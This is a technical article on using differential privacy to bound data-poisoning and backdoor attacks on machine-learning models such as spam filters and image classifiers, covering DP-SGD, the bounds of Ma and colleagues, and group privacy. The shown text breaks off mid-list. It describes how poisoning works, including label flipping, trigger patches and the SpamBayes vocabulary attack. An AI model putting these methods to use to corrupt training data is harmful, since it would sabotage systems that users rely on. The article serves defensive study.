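# Differential privacy as a defence against data poisoning

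## Data poisoning and differential privacy

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters records in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model errs in a way that suits the attacker. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if changing one record in its data changes the probability of any given result only by a limited amount. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006 to protect the people whose data go into published statistics, but the same limit applies to a record that an attacker has planted or altered. For this reason, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proposed differentially private training as a general defence against poisoning in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*.

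### How an attacker poisons a training set

Spam filters were an early target of data poisoning. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes a 2008 attack by Nelson and colleagues on SpamBayes, a filter that scores messages by how often their words have appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam filled with words common in ordinary mail. These messages are correctly labelled as spam, but each one makes words like "meeting" or "invoice" look slightly more typical of spam. After the filter is retrained, it starts sending the victim's legitimate mail to the spam folder. An attacker who has seen some of that mail can copy its vocabulary closely, while one who hasn't can use words from a dictionary. Both need only the ability to send the victim email.

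The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) groups poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. In its taxonomy, the SpamBayes attack is an availability attack, which lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs until the model is unusable. Such attacks tend to be easy to notice because they lower the accuracy that developers routinely measure. The crude version, which only flips labels, may also have to poison a large share of the training set.

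A targeted attack aims at one chosen input, or a handful. For example, an attacker might want a malware detector to pass a single file, regardless of how it treats others. This is easy if the attacker controls the labels. They can insert several records that resemble the target but have the wrong label, and the model learns the wrong answer for the target while its average accuracy hardly changes.

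In a backdoor attack, the model errs whenever the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had picked, so the classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input at the time of use.

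A subpopulation attack needs no trigger and targets every member of a naturally occurring group, such as patients over eighty in a medical dataset. The model still works normally for everyone else. NIST classifies the attack as targeted poisoning, but it differs in scale because the number of poisoned records required is proportional to the size of the group. This matters a good deal for any defence that works record by record.

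Attackers also differ in what they can do to the data. Ma and colleagues let the attacker insert, delete and relabel records and alter their features, up to a total of k changes. Real attackers often can do less. For example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or some other outside process then determines whether the file is labelled "malware". NIST calls attacks made without control over the labels clean-label attacks, and the SpamBayes attack is one example.

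Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query the model. Many attackers fall somewhere between the two. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole clean training set and the learning algorithm, including the distribution of its random noise, and so knows everything except the noise actually drawn. This assumption is sensible for proofs, because a defence that works against this attacker also works against weaker ones. However, it leaves out attackers who can tamper with the source code, including the random number generator, whom NIST lists separately. An attacker who can choose the noise can defeat any guarantee that depends on it.

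### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset D and returns an output, which may be a single number or an entire trained model. Because M makes random choices, running it twice on the same data can give two different outputs, and what D determines is a probability distribution over outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and for every set S of possible outputs,

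Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Replacing D′ with D can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε and then add at most δ. The same bound holds when the datasets are exchanged. S can be any set of outcomes, such as the models that send a particular email to the spam folder, and the definition covers it even if nobody thought of it in advance.

The probabilities in the definition come only from the algorithm's randomness, and the definition doesn't assume that the data are typical or honestly supplied. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) emphasises that its protection of one record allows for an adversary who controls some or even all of the others.

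The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values make it stronger. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, so it is very private but useless. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The survey *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) reports that people who publish simple statistics usually keep ε below 1, while deep learning practitioners usually accept values up to 10. Raising ε from 1 to 10 weakens the guarantee far more than it may seem, because a factor of 22,000 is enough to raise an outcome's probability from 1 in 22,000 to near certainty.

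Differential privacy with δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. A positive δ allows the guarantee to fail some of the time. In the worst case, an algorithm can satisfy the definition and still publish, with probability δ for each record, something only that record could have produced. Over n records, this exposes nδ people on average, or ten people for a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, so the usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n. *How to DP-fy ML* points out that the Gaussian noise common in machine learning does not fail this abruptly; where its guarantee at a given ε breaks, a looser guarantee at a larger ε still holds.

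### Two meanings of "differ by one record"

The definition does not specify what it means for D and D′ to differ by one record, and two interpretations are common. In what NIST calls *unbounded differential privacy*, one dataset has an extra person's data, so the two sizes differ. In what it calls *bounded differential privacy*, one person's data have changed, so the sizes are equal and the algorithm may publish the size without noise. Researchers more often call these add-or-remove and replace-one, respectively.

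A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so it can count as two changes. For example, if a sum consists of numbers between −1 and 1, removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2. In general, an algorithm that is (ε, δ)-private for additions and removals is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private for replacements. A guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ therefore becomes ε = 2 and δ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. The doubling is a worst case. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, a replacement changes the sum by at most 1, the same limit as for an addition or removal.

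An attacker can poison a dataset by inserting a record, which counts as an addition, or by relabelling or altering one, which counts as a replacement. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Membership* that most software libraries for private training compute ε for additions and removals, so a developer who relies on the library's figure when concerned about relabelled records will overestimate the model's protection.

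Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether the gap shows up in practice. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In half of 2,500 training runs they kept one particular record, and in the other half they replaced it with one built to push the model the opposite way. An observer could tell the two kinds of model apart better than the add-or-remove ε permits, though not better than an ε computed for replacements permits. The effect was clearest when each training step used a large part of the data. When they trained a network from scratch on shopping records, planting a record was no longer enough to exceed the add-or-remove limit, and they had to plant gradients directly to exceed it. The protection is therefore weaker in practice, at least for fine-tuning, but how much an attacker can exploit this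 depends on the set-up. They also recommend computing ε for replacements directly where the algorithm allows it, as this gives a tighter value than doubling the add-or-remove ε.

Authors differ on what counts as a change to the dataset. Abadi and colleagues count additions and removals, whereas *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) counts replacements. Published values of ε can therefore be compared only after checking which definition each paper uses.

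### Noise on a mean

The simplest private algorithm adds noise to a number. Suppose n people each report a value between 0 and 1, n is public, and someone wants to publish the mean. Replacing one person's value changes the sum by at most 1, and so changes the mean by at most 1/n. This maximum change, 1/n, is called the sensitivity of the mean.

The Laplace mechanism publishes the true mean plus a random number Z from the Laplace distribution, which has density exp(−|z|/b)/(2b), a sharp peak at zero with tails falling away evenly on both sides. The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε, so here

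b = (1/n)/ε = 1/(nε).

This is the right amount because the density drops by a factor of e for every distance b from the peak. Replacing one record shifts the peak by at most 1/n, which equals εb, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 0.002, and the published figure lies within 0.006 of the true mean 95 per cent of the time. An attacker who changes one 0 to a 1 shifts the mean by 0.001, which the noise masks. With 100,000 people, the same ε requires a hundred times less noise because each person affects the mean a hundred times less.

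All of this depends on the values having limits. If people could report any number, a single extreme report, such as ten billion, could move the mean wherever its author wanted, and no finite amount of noise could hide every possible report. The standard remedy is clipping, in which the algorithm forces every value into a fixed range before adding them up. Training a neural network presents the same problem and uses the same remedy.

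Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the data, is private with the same ε and δ. For example, one can round the published mean, compare it with a threshold or feed it into another program. This property is called post-processing. It holds because any event about the result of the later computation is also an event about the original output, and the definition already covers every such event. Post-processing matters for poisoning because a model's predictions are computations on the model, so if the training was private, the model's classification of any single email is private too.

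The condition about not going back to the data is easy to break by accident. *How to DP-fy ML* lists three common causes: the tokeniser that splits text into units, layers that normalise each example using the rest of its batch, and the search for good training settings. Each can use the raw records outside the protected part of the algorithm, in which case the stated ε no longer applies to the whole system.

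### Private training, one step at a time

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, which may number in the millions, to reduce a loss that measures its error on the training records. Abadi and colleagues make this private by adding noise at each step of training. They explain that adding noise only to the finished parameters fails because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move them, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless.

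The result is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of records, computes how the loss on that batch changes with each parameter (the gradient), and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. One step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch. Each of the n records enters independently with probability q, so a batch holds L = qn records on average.
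2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and clip it to length C, by dividing it by the larger of 1 and ‖g‖/C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.3 stays as it is, and one of length 50 shrinks to length 1 without changing direction.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the parameters θ.

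As a formula, with gᵢ for the gradient of record i,

θ_new = θ − (η/L) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise ].

Each gradient has to be clipped before the gradients are summed. Developers often clip gradients to keep training stable, and for that purpose clipping the average is usually enough. It is not enough here, because one enormous gradient could dominate the average before it is clipped. When each gradient is clipped separately, adding a record changes the sum by at most C, and replacing one can change it by as much as 2C if the new gradient points in the opposite direction to the old one. At σ = 4, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation four times the most that an added record can contribute. Clipping without noise would still limit each record's influence on a step, but Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) remark in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that clipping alone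 gives no formal privacy.

Gaussian noise replaces Laplace noise because a gradient has many coordinates. The Laplace mechanism needs noise in proportion to the sum of the sizes of the changes in all coordinates, while the Gaussian mechanism needs noise only in proportion to the straight-line length of the change, which can be far smaller. The drawback is that the Gaussian mechanism requires a δ above zero.

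A single step trains the model very little, so DP-SGD takes thousands of them, each using the data again. Under the basic rule, the ε values of the steps add up, so ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01 each give ε = 100, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Two things bring the total down. First, a record enters each batch only with probability q, so it is usually absent from the step, and this multiplies the step's ε by roughly q when ε is small. Second, the worst case does not occur at every step. The noise sometimes makes the output look more like the product of D and sometimes more like that of D′, and over many steps these effects partly cancel. Abadi and colleagues developed the moments accountant, a method of calculation that uses this cancellation, and under it the total grows with the square root of the number of steps.

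"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" obtains ε ≈ 1.26 for batches of 1 per cent of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, where the best previous general theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34. This reduces e^ε from above 11,000 to about 3.5. The algorithm, noise and model are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the mathematical analysis. Later numerical methods give even tighter bounds.

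That calculation assumes that an independent draw decides whether each record enters each batch. Abadi and colleagues write that in practice they shuffled the records and divided the list into batches, because that is faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) treats these as separate schemes, and an ε calculated for one does not automatically hold for the other.

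The guarantee for DP-SGD covers the entire sequence of noisy gradients, and the final model inherits it as post-processing.

A privacy attacker examines the trained model to work out whether the training set was D or D′, while a poisoner changes D into D′ in the hope of producing a different model. If the algorithm behaves nearly the same on both datasets, the privacy attacker learns little and the poisoner has little effect. NIST says that the defence follows directly from the definition of differential privacy, but warns that private models may be less accurate. The definition covers a change to only one record, whereas the spammer of 2008 could send more than one message. Within that limit, both privacy and resistance to poisoning require that no single record have much effect on the model.

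## The bound for one poisoned record

The definition of differential privacy already contains a bound on poisoning. Let D be the clean training set and D′ the same set after an attacker has changed one record. Let S be the set of models on which the attack succeeds, such as every spam filter that blocks a particular invoice. If training on D produces a model in S with probability p, then training on D′ produces one with probability at most

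e^ε · p + δ.

Suppose a filter trained on clean mail with ε = 0.5 has a 1 per cent chance of blocking the invoice. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 1.65 per cent, plus δ, which at 10⁻⁵ is a thousandth of a percentage point. With ε = 10 the formula gives a bound of 220, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 1.

The definition also limits how far one poisoned record can reduce the attack's chance of failing. Leaving δ aside, that chance is 1 − p on clean data, and poisoning can divide it by at most e^ε. The attack therefore succeeds with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)e^−ε. The bound pe^ε also holds, so the lower of the two applies. At ε = 0.5, the bound based on failures is lower whenever p is above about 38 per cent. For example, if a cleanly trained filter would block the invoice half the time, this bound is 70 per cent, while pe^ε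 is 82 per cent.

Proving a bound below 1.65 per cent requires knowing more about the algorithm than that it is differentially private at ε = 0.5. Suppose an algorithm blocks the invoice with probability 1 per cent if a certain record is intact, and 1.65 per cent if someone has altered it. This algorithm is differentially private at ε = 0.5, and an attacker who alters that record reaches the bound exactly.

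*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the algorithm's privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. An algorithm satisfies many pairs of ε and δ. Developers usually publish one with a tiny δ, but another may give a better bound on poisoning. For example, a single release might add Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is four times the most that one record can change the result. At δ = 10⁻⁵, its ε is about 0.93, which lets an attacker's 1 per cent chance of success rise to 2.5 per cent. The same noise also satisfies ε = 0.55 and δ = 0.0016, which lowers the bound to 1.9 per cent. That δ would be alarming in a privacy guarantee for a million people, but here it adds only 0.16 percentage points to the attacker's chance.

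### The attacker's expected cost

An attack can also partly succeed, so Ma and colleagues assign each model θ a cost C(θ), which is lower when the model better suits the attacker. If the attacker wants the model's parameters to be near some target, the cost can be half the squared distance from the target. If the attacker wants the model to give particular wrong labels to a set of inputs, the cost can be the model's average loss measured against those labels. If the attacker wants errors of any kind, the cost is the negative of the average loss on the correct labels, so a larger loss means a lower cost.

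Training is random, so the attacker can only aim at an average. Ma and colleagues define the attack cost as

J(D) = E[C(M(D))],

where E is the average over the noise in training. The attacker searches for the poisoned set with the lowest J among all sets within k changes of the clean one. Their Lemma 2 deals with a single change under pure differential privacy:

J(D′) ≥ e^−ε · J(D) if C is never negative,

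J(D′) ≥ e^ε · J(D) if C is never positive.

At ε = 0.5, an attacker cannot reduce an expected cost of 2 below 1.21 or raise an average loss of 0.30 above 0.49.

The proof applies the definition to many sets of models and adds up the results. Suppose that C is never negative, and pick any threshold a. The models that cost more than a form a set of outcomes, so

Pr[C(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(M(D′)) > a].

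Now integrate both sides over all thresholds from 0 to infinity. A model with a cost of 3 exceeds every threshold between 0 and 3 and none above, so it contributes exactly 3 to the integral. The integral of the probabilities is therefore the expected cost, and

J(D) = ∫ Pr[C(M(D)) > a] da ≤ e^ε · ∫ Pr[C(M(D′)) > a] da = e^ε · J(D′).

Dividing by e^ε gives the lemma. The same argument works for costs that are never positive if we use the models whose cost is below a and swap D and D′.

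The probability bounds are special cases of the lemma. If a model scores −1 when the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, J is −p, and the lemma limits the new probability of success to e^ε · p. If a model scores 1 when the attack fails and 0 otherwise, the lemma gives the limit calculated from failures.

### Why a positive δ needs a limit on the cost

When δ is above zero, the inequality at each threshold has an extra δ on the right. Adding δ at every threshold from 0 to infinity gives an infinite total, and the proof breaks down. In Lemma 5, Ma and colleagues assume that the cost never exceeds some number C̄ in size. No model then costs more than C̄, so the integral can stop there, and the extra terms add up to C̄δ:

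J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′) + C̄δ, and so J(D′) ≥ e^−ε · (J(D) − C̄δ).

For costs that are never positive, the result is J(D′) ≥ e^ε · J(D) − C̄δ.

The proof needs this assumption. An algorithm could treat D and D′ alike, except that on D′ it produces a model with a loss of a billion with probability 10⁻⁵. It would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, yet one poisoned record would raise the expected loss by 10,000. Squared distance and the usual losses for training classifiers have no upper limit, so Lemma 5 doesn't apply to them directly. One remedy is to measure the error rate instead, which never exceeds 1. Another is to confine the parameters to a bounded region, as Ma and colleagues do for ridge regression.

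A positive δ also weakens the conclusion. Under pure differential privacy, an attacker who starts from a positive expected cost can never reduce it to zero. With a positive δ, Lemma 5 no longer rules this out if the cost is non-negative and J(D) is at or below C̄δ.

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) criticises the lower bound on J as loose. It may well be loose for a particular learning algorithm, and the attacks that Ma and colleagues tried did not reach it. They suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the bound may be loose because its proof uses no property of the learning algorithm except its privacy.

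### What the bound depends on

The training must be random. A deterministic algorithm gives each outcome a probability of 0 or 1, so it can satisfy the definition with δ below 1 only by ignoring the data. The bound also assumes that the attacker chooses the poisoned record without knowing the noise drawn. Suppose that 50 candidate records each make the attack succeed on a separate 1.65 per cent of the possible draws. An attacker who must choose a record before seeing the noise succeeds 1.65 per cent of the time, while one who sees the noise first can pick whichever record works and succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A leaked random seed would give the attacker this advantage.

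The defence needs noise only during training. Ma and colleagues contrast this with an earlier defence against inputs altered at the time of use, which is also based on differential privacy but requires the classifier to make randomised predictions. A privately trained filter can treat the same email the same way every time, so the 1.65 per cent is a share of training runs. The one filter the developer deploys either blocks the invoice or doesn't, and the attacker may be able to find out which by sending it.

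In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input. The bound still applies if S is the set of models that misclassify the input with its trigger, but p is then the chance that a cleanly trained model misclassifies it. If the trigger often causes a clean model to make this error, p is high and the bound is of little use. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, address this by adding noise to the test input as well as to the training data.

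Like the definition of differential privacy, the bound holds regardless of the attacker's method, computing power or knowledge of the other records. Relabelling a record counts as replacing it, so the developer needs the ε for replacements to bound the effect of that attack.

A larger gap is that the bound limits only the change from clean behaviour, which may already be bad. Suppose private training on clean data leads to a misdiagnosis of a certain patient 40 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.5, one poisoned record can raise this to at most 64 per cent, but ordinary training might have led to the correct diagnosis every time.

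In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) object that developers can't use the result of Ma and colleagues to decide whether to adopt private training as a defence, because it compares a poisoned private model only with a clean private model, never with a non-private one. They consider it more useful to someone who has to train privately anyway, perhaps because of regulation, and wants to know how robust the model will be. They also trained private logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and found that the images that were easiest to attack by poisoning also tended to be the ones that clean private models most often got wrong (the correlation between poisoning damage and private accuracy was −0.83). This was a small linear model, and the pattern may not carry over to neural networks.

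### Settings chosen on poisoned data

A poisoned record can affect the model through the choice of training settings (hyperparameters), which the guarantee may not cover. Developers usually train many times to choose these settings, such as the learning rate or the penalty on large parameters. If they use ordinary training for this search and then train privately once, the ε of the final run bounds only the difference between training on D and on D′ with the same settings, but the poisoned record may have changed the settings too.

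Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, built an example with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a line. Its one setting was the weight given to misclassified training points. On 40 clean points, raising the weight made the classifier less accurate. After they added 8 outliers to one class, the best weight was about 8. They were concerned that the chosen weight reveals whether the outliers were in the data, but an attacker could also plant such outliers to change the weight. The same concern arises with a single record. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) plots the learned penalty against the position of one point injected by an attacker, where the developer tunes the penalty on clean held-out data.

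The remedy is to make every tuning run private and count all of them towards the total ε. Returning the best of m runs can raise that total to mε, so twenty runs at ε = 0.5 can give a total of 10 and a vacuous bound for the invoice. Papernot and Steinke show that choosing the number of runs at random, from a suitable distribution, limits the total to 2ε under pure differential privacy. The attacker's ceiling in the invoice example then rises from 1.65 to 2.72 per cent. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) confirms that the general bound on the privacy loss from such a selection is tight for some algorithms, but finds that it is not tight for DP-SGD, where the actual loss may be lower.

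*How to DP-fy ML* recommends that developers publish an ε for the final training run and, ideally, a larger one that includes the tuning. A bound on the effect of poisoning must use the larger ε if the attacker could tamper with the data used for tuning.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument began with auctions. A seller who sets a price from what buyers say they would pay gives them a reason to lie. In a January 2007 talk, *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry (2007) argued that a private pricing rule gives each participant little influence on the outcome, and so little to gain by lying. McSherry and Talwar added in their paper of the same title that the protection extends to coalitions of participants.

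Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, a survey of this work, define pure differential privacy by an inequality on averages. For every function u of the outcome that is never negative,

E[u(M(D))] ≤ e^ε · E[u(M(D′))].

This is Lemma 2 with a bidder's gain in place of an attacker's cost, so the mathematics existed well before Ma and colleagues applied it to poisoning. Pai and Roth also point out a drawback: when no single report matters much, a bidder gains about the same from any report and so has little reason to tell the truth. Training has a similar drawback, because a single honest record that would correct the model has as little influence as a single poisoned one.

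An informal post from October 2017, *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, applied the idea directly to poisoning. It uses the Netflix dataset, which has about 100 million ratings of 20,000 films by 500,000 users. One user might try to promote a film by giving bad ratings to all the others, and an algorithm that is differentially private for each user would limit the effect. But the average film has only 5,000 ratings, so if 1 per cent of users (5,000) were malicious, their ratings could outweigh the honest ones. The post's author hoped that the cost of opening accounts would keep such attacks small, but acknowledged that the attacker decides how many accounts to use.

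## Group privacy: how the bound weakens as poisoned records are added

An attacker who can plant one record can usually plant several. Differential privacy is defined in terms of one changed record, but it also limits the effect of k changed records, because k changes can be made one at a time. Researchers call this property group privacy because, in the original setting, the k records belong to a group of people.

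### One change at a time

Let D₀ be the clean training set, D₁ the same set after one change, and so on up to D_k, the set that the attacker wants. Let p_i be the probability that training on D_i produces a model on which the attack succeeds. Each set differs from the one before by one record, so under pure differential privacy p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀, then p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ ≤ e^2ε · p₀, and after k changes

p_k ≤ e^kε · p₀.

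An algorithm that is private at ε for one record is therefore private at kε for k records. This holds even if the attacker never creates the intermediate datasets, because the definition covers every pair of datasets that differ by one record.

A positive δ makes the sum slightly more complicated, because each new step multiplies the δ left over from the earlier steps as well as the probability. After three changes the leftovers are δ(1 + e^ε + e^2ε). This is a geometric series, so for k changes

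p_k ≤ e^kε · p₀ + δ · (e^kε − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Jagielski and colleagues give the lemma in this form and note that it covers poisoning attacks that add several points. Many papers use a looser version in which the second term is k · e^kε · δ. Vadhan (2017) points out in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* that the same proof allows 1/(e^ε − 1) in place of the factor k.

If the spam filter has ε = 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of blocking the invoice after clean training, then, ignoring δ, five poisoned records can raise that chance to at most 12 per cent, and nine to at most 90 per cent. At ten records, e^kε is about 148, so this bound exceeds 100 per cent and is no longer useful. The limit based on failures still holds, but it only guarantees that the attack fails in at least 0.99/148, or about 0.67 per cent, of training runs.

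The δ term can also make the bound vacuous. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it adds 0.00001 to the bound for one record, 0.95 for twelve and 2.57 for thirteen. The lemma therefore cannot rule out that thirteen poisoned records make every model block the invoice, even if clean training never produces a model that does. The limit based on failures becomes vacuous too, because it subtracts the same term. In the looser version of the lemma, the term exceeds 1 at ten records. The δ term matters more for outcomes that are very rare after clean training, because for an attack that starts from a 1 per cent chance, the first term already exceeds 1 at five records.

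If the filter's ε of 0.5 is defined for adding or removing one record, relabelling a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Five relabelled records then count as ten changes, so the bound for k = 10 applies, and that bound is vacuous.

### The attacker's expected cost after k changes

The same chain works for J, the attacker's expected cost. Theorem 1 of Ma and colleagues applies their one-record lemma k times under pure differential privacy:

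J(D′) ≥ e^−kε · J(D) if C is never negative,

J(D′) ≥ e^kε · J(D) if C is never positive.

At ε = 0.5, an attacker who changes five records cannot reduce an expected cost of 2 below 0.16 or raise an average loss of 0.30 above 3.65.

Corollary 3 rearranges the theorem to give the minimum number of changes an attacker needs. To divide a non-negative expected cost by τ, or to multiply an average loss by τ, the attacker must change at least (1/ε) · ln τ records, rounded up. At ε = 0.5, halving the cost takes at least 2 changes, a tenfold reduction 5, and a hundredfold reduction 10. At ε = 0.1, these minimums are 7, 24 and 47. An attack that makes this many changes may still fail.

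Theorem 4 covers a positive δ and, like the one-record version, requires a cost that never exceeds C̄ in size. If A stands for C̄δ/(e^ε − 1), the theorem is

J(D′) ≥ e^−kε · (J(D) + A) − A if C is between 0 and C̄,

J(D′) ≥ e^kε · (J(D) − A) + A if C is between −C̄ and 0.

The cost also cannot go below 0 in the first case or below −C̄ in the second. The proof starts from the one-record result, J_i ≥ e^−ε · (J_{i−1} − C̄δ), where J_i is the expected cost after i changes. Adding A to both sides turns this into J_i + A ≥ e^−ε · (J_{i−1} + A), so each change simply multiplies J + A by at least e^−ε, and k changes multiply it by at least e^−kε. For negative costs, the proof subtracts A instead. (The printed proof has e^−ε where it should have e^ε in that half, but the theorem itself is correct.)

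Corollary 6 again solves for k. For a non-negative cost, the attacker needs at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln[ (J(D) + A) / (J(D)/τ + A) ]

changes to divide the cost by τ. Now let τ go to infinity, which means reducing the cost to zero. Under pure differential privacy A is zero, so the required k is infinite and no number of changes is enough. With a positive δ, the required k is finite. For example, suppose the cost is 1 when the filter delivers the invoice and 0 when it blocks it, so that J(D) = 0.99. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem stops ruling out a cost of zero at 23 changes.

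Ma and colleagues conclude that an attacker "might" then be able to reach zero. Whether any attack does so depends on the algorithm. The practical difference is small in this example, because with 23 changed records, pure differential privacy guarantees only that the attack fails about once in 100,000 training runs.

For a cost that is never positive, the corresponding minimum number of changes is (1/ε) · ln[(τJ(D) − A)/(J(D) − A)]. Raising a classifier's error rate from 2 to 50 per cent at ε = 0.5 takes at least seven changes, and this minimum is the same with a δ of 10⁻⁵.

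The same property protects McSherry and Talwar's private auctions against coalitions, where the k changed records are the bids of people who have agreed to lie together. But a bidder has to find partners, while a poisoner can often write all k records alone.

### An algorithm that reaches the bound

Some simple algorithms reach the lemma's bound, although it holds for every differentially private algorithm and so could be loose for most of them. Suppose a mail provider counts how many users have reported a sender as spam, adds Laplace noise, and blocks the sender if the result is above a threshold. One extra report changes the count by 1, so noise with scale 2 gives ε = 0.5. If the threshold is 7.8 above the number of honest reports, the provider blocks an innocent sender about 1 per cent of the time, because that is how often the noise exceeds 7.8.

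Five false reports bring the count to 2.8 below the threshold. The noise exceeds 2.8 about 12 per cent of the time, which equals the lemma's limit. The two are equal because the tail of the Laplace distribution shrinks by the same factor for every unit of distance, so each false report multiplies the chance of a block by e^0.5. They stay equal up to seven false reports, when the chance is 33 per cent. After that the count passes the threshold and the chance rises more slowly. At ten false reports it is 83 per cent, while the lemma's limit based on failures is 99.3 per cent.

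*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proves a group privacy theorem that closes this gap. Differential privacy limits both how fast the chance of success can grow with each change and how fast the chance of failure can shrink. The lemma applies only one of these limits to all k changes, whereas the theorem applies whichever gives the lower chance of success at each change. In the spam example, the limit on success applies for the first eight records and the limit on failure afterwards, which gives 55 per cent at eight records, 72 per cent at nine and 83 per cent at ten. The paper also shows that this bound cannot be improved in general, and that it converges to the exact behaviour of Laplace noise as k grows and ε shrinks in proportion.

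The exponential growth is therefore real, at least until the attack is more likely to succeed than fail. The 0.67 per cent chance of failure at ten records is partly an artefact of the weaker method, since the better one guarantees a chance of about 17 per cent.

### Gaussian noise

A single pair of ε and δ poorly describes the Gaussian noise that DP-SGD adds when k is large. Dong and colleagues describe it with one number, μ. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling D from D′ by its output is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. A sum with Gaussian noise satisfies this definition if the standard deviation of the noise is the sensitivity divided by μ. At μ = 0.5, that standard deviation is twice the most that one record can contribute.

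To see what this means for poisoning, imagine that the attack succeeds when a noisy score passes a threshold. If this happens 1 per cent of the time after clean training, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. One poisoned record can move the mean up by at most μ standard deviations, and k records can move it by at most kμ. The chance of success is then at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ),

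where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Dong and colleagues prove that a μ-private algorithm is kμ-private for groups of k, so the formula applies to any such algorithm, including one that trains a whole model.

Gaussian noise with μ = 0.5 also satisfies ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so we can compare the two methods on the same algorithm. The table shows the highest possible chance of success for an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time after clean training.

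| Poisoned records | Group privacy lemma (ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁵) | Gaussian formula (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 55% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 99.996% | 57% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.6% |

The Gaussian formula is much better for two to five records, but at ten it guarantees almost nothing. These figures are exact for the noisy score, because an attacker who can raise the score by the full amount with every record reaches them. Six records weaken the guarantee from μ = 0.5, which Dong and colleagues consider reasonably private, to μ = 3, which they consider "basically non-private".

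The formula also shows that the collapse at thirteen records in the example with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ doesn't happen with Gaussian noise. Noise that just meets this guarantee has a μ of about 0.27, so thirteen poisoned records can raise a 1 per cent chance to at most 88 per cent. That is a weak guarantee, but the lemma gives none. The Gaussian formula never reaches 100 per cent for any finite k, so an algorithm can have a positive δ without ever letting the attacker's cost fall to zero.

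### Poisoned records in random batches

DP-SGD also samples a random batch at each step, so it rarely uses all the poisoned records together. Suppose an attacker has inserted ten records and each enters a batch with probability 1 per cent. About 90 per cent of batches contain none of them, 9 per cent contain one, and 0.4 per cent contain two or more.

*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) uses this fact to compute the guarantee for k added records directly.

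1. Hold the honest part of the batch fixed. It has the same distribution whether or not the attacker has added anything, so it can't help anyone tell the two datasets apart.
2. Measure everything in units of the clipping length. If j poisoned records are in the batch, their clipped gradients shift the sum by at most j. This maximum occurs when all j gradients have full length and point in the same direction.
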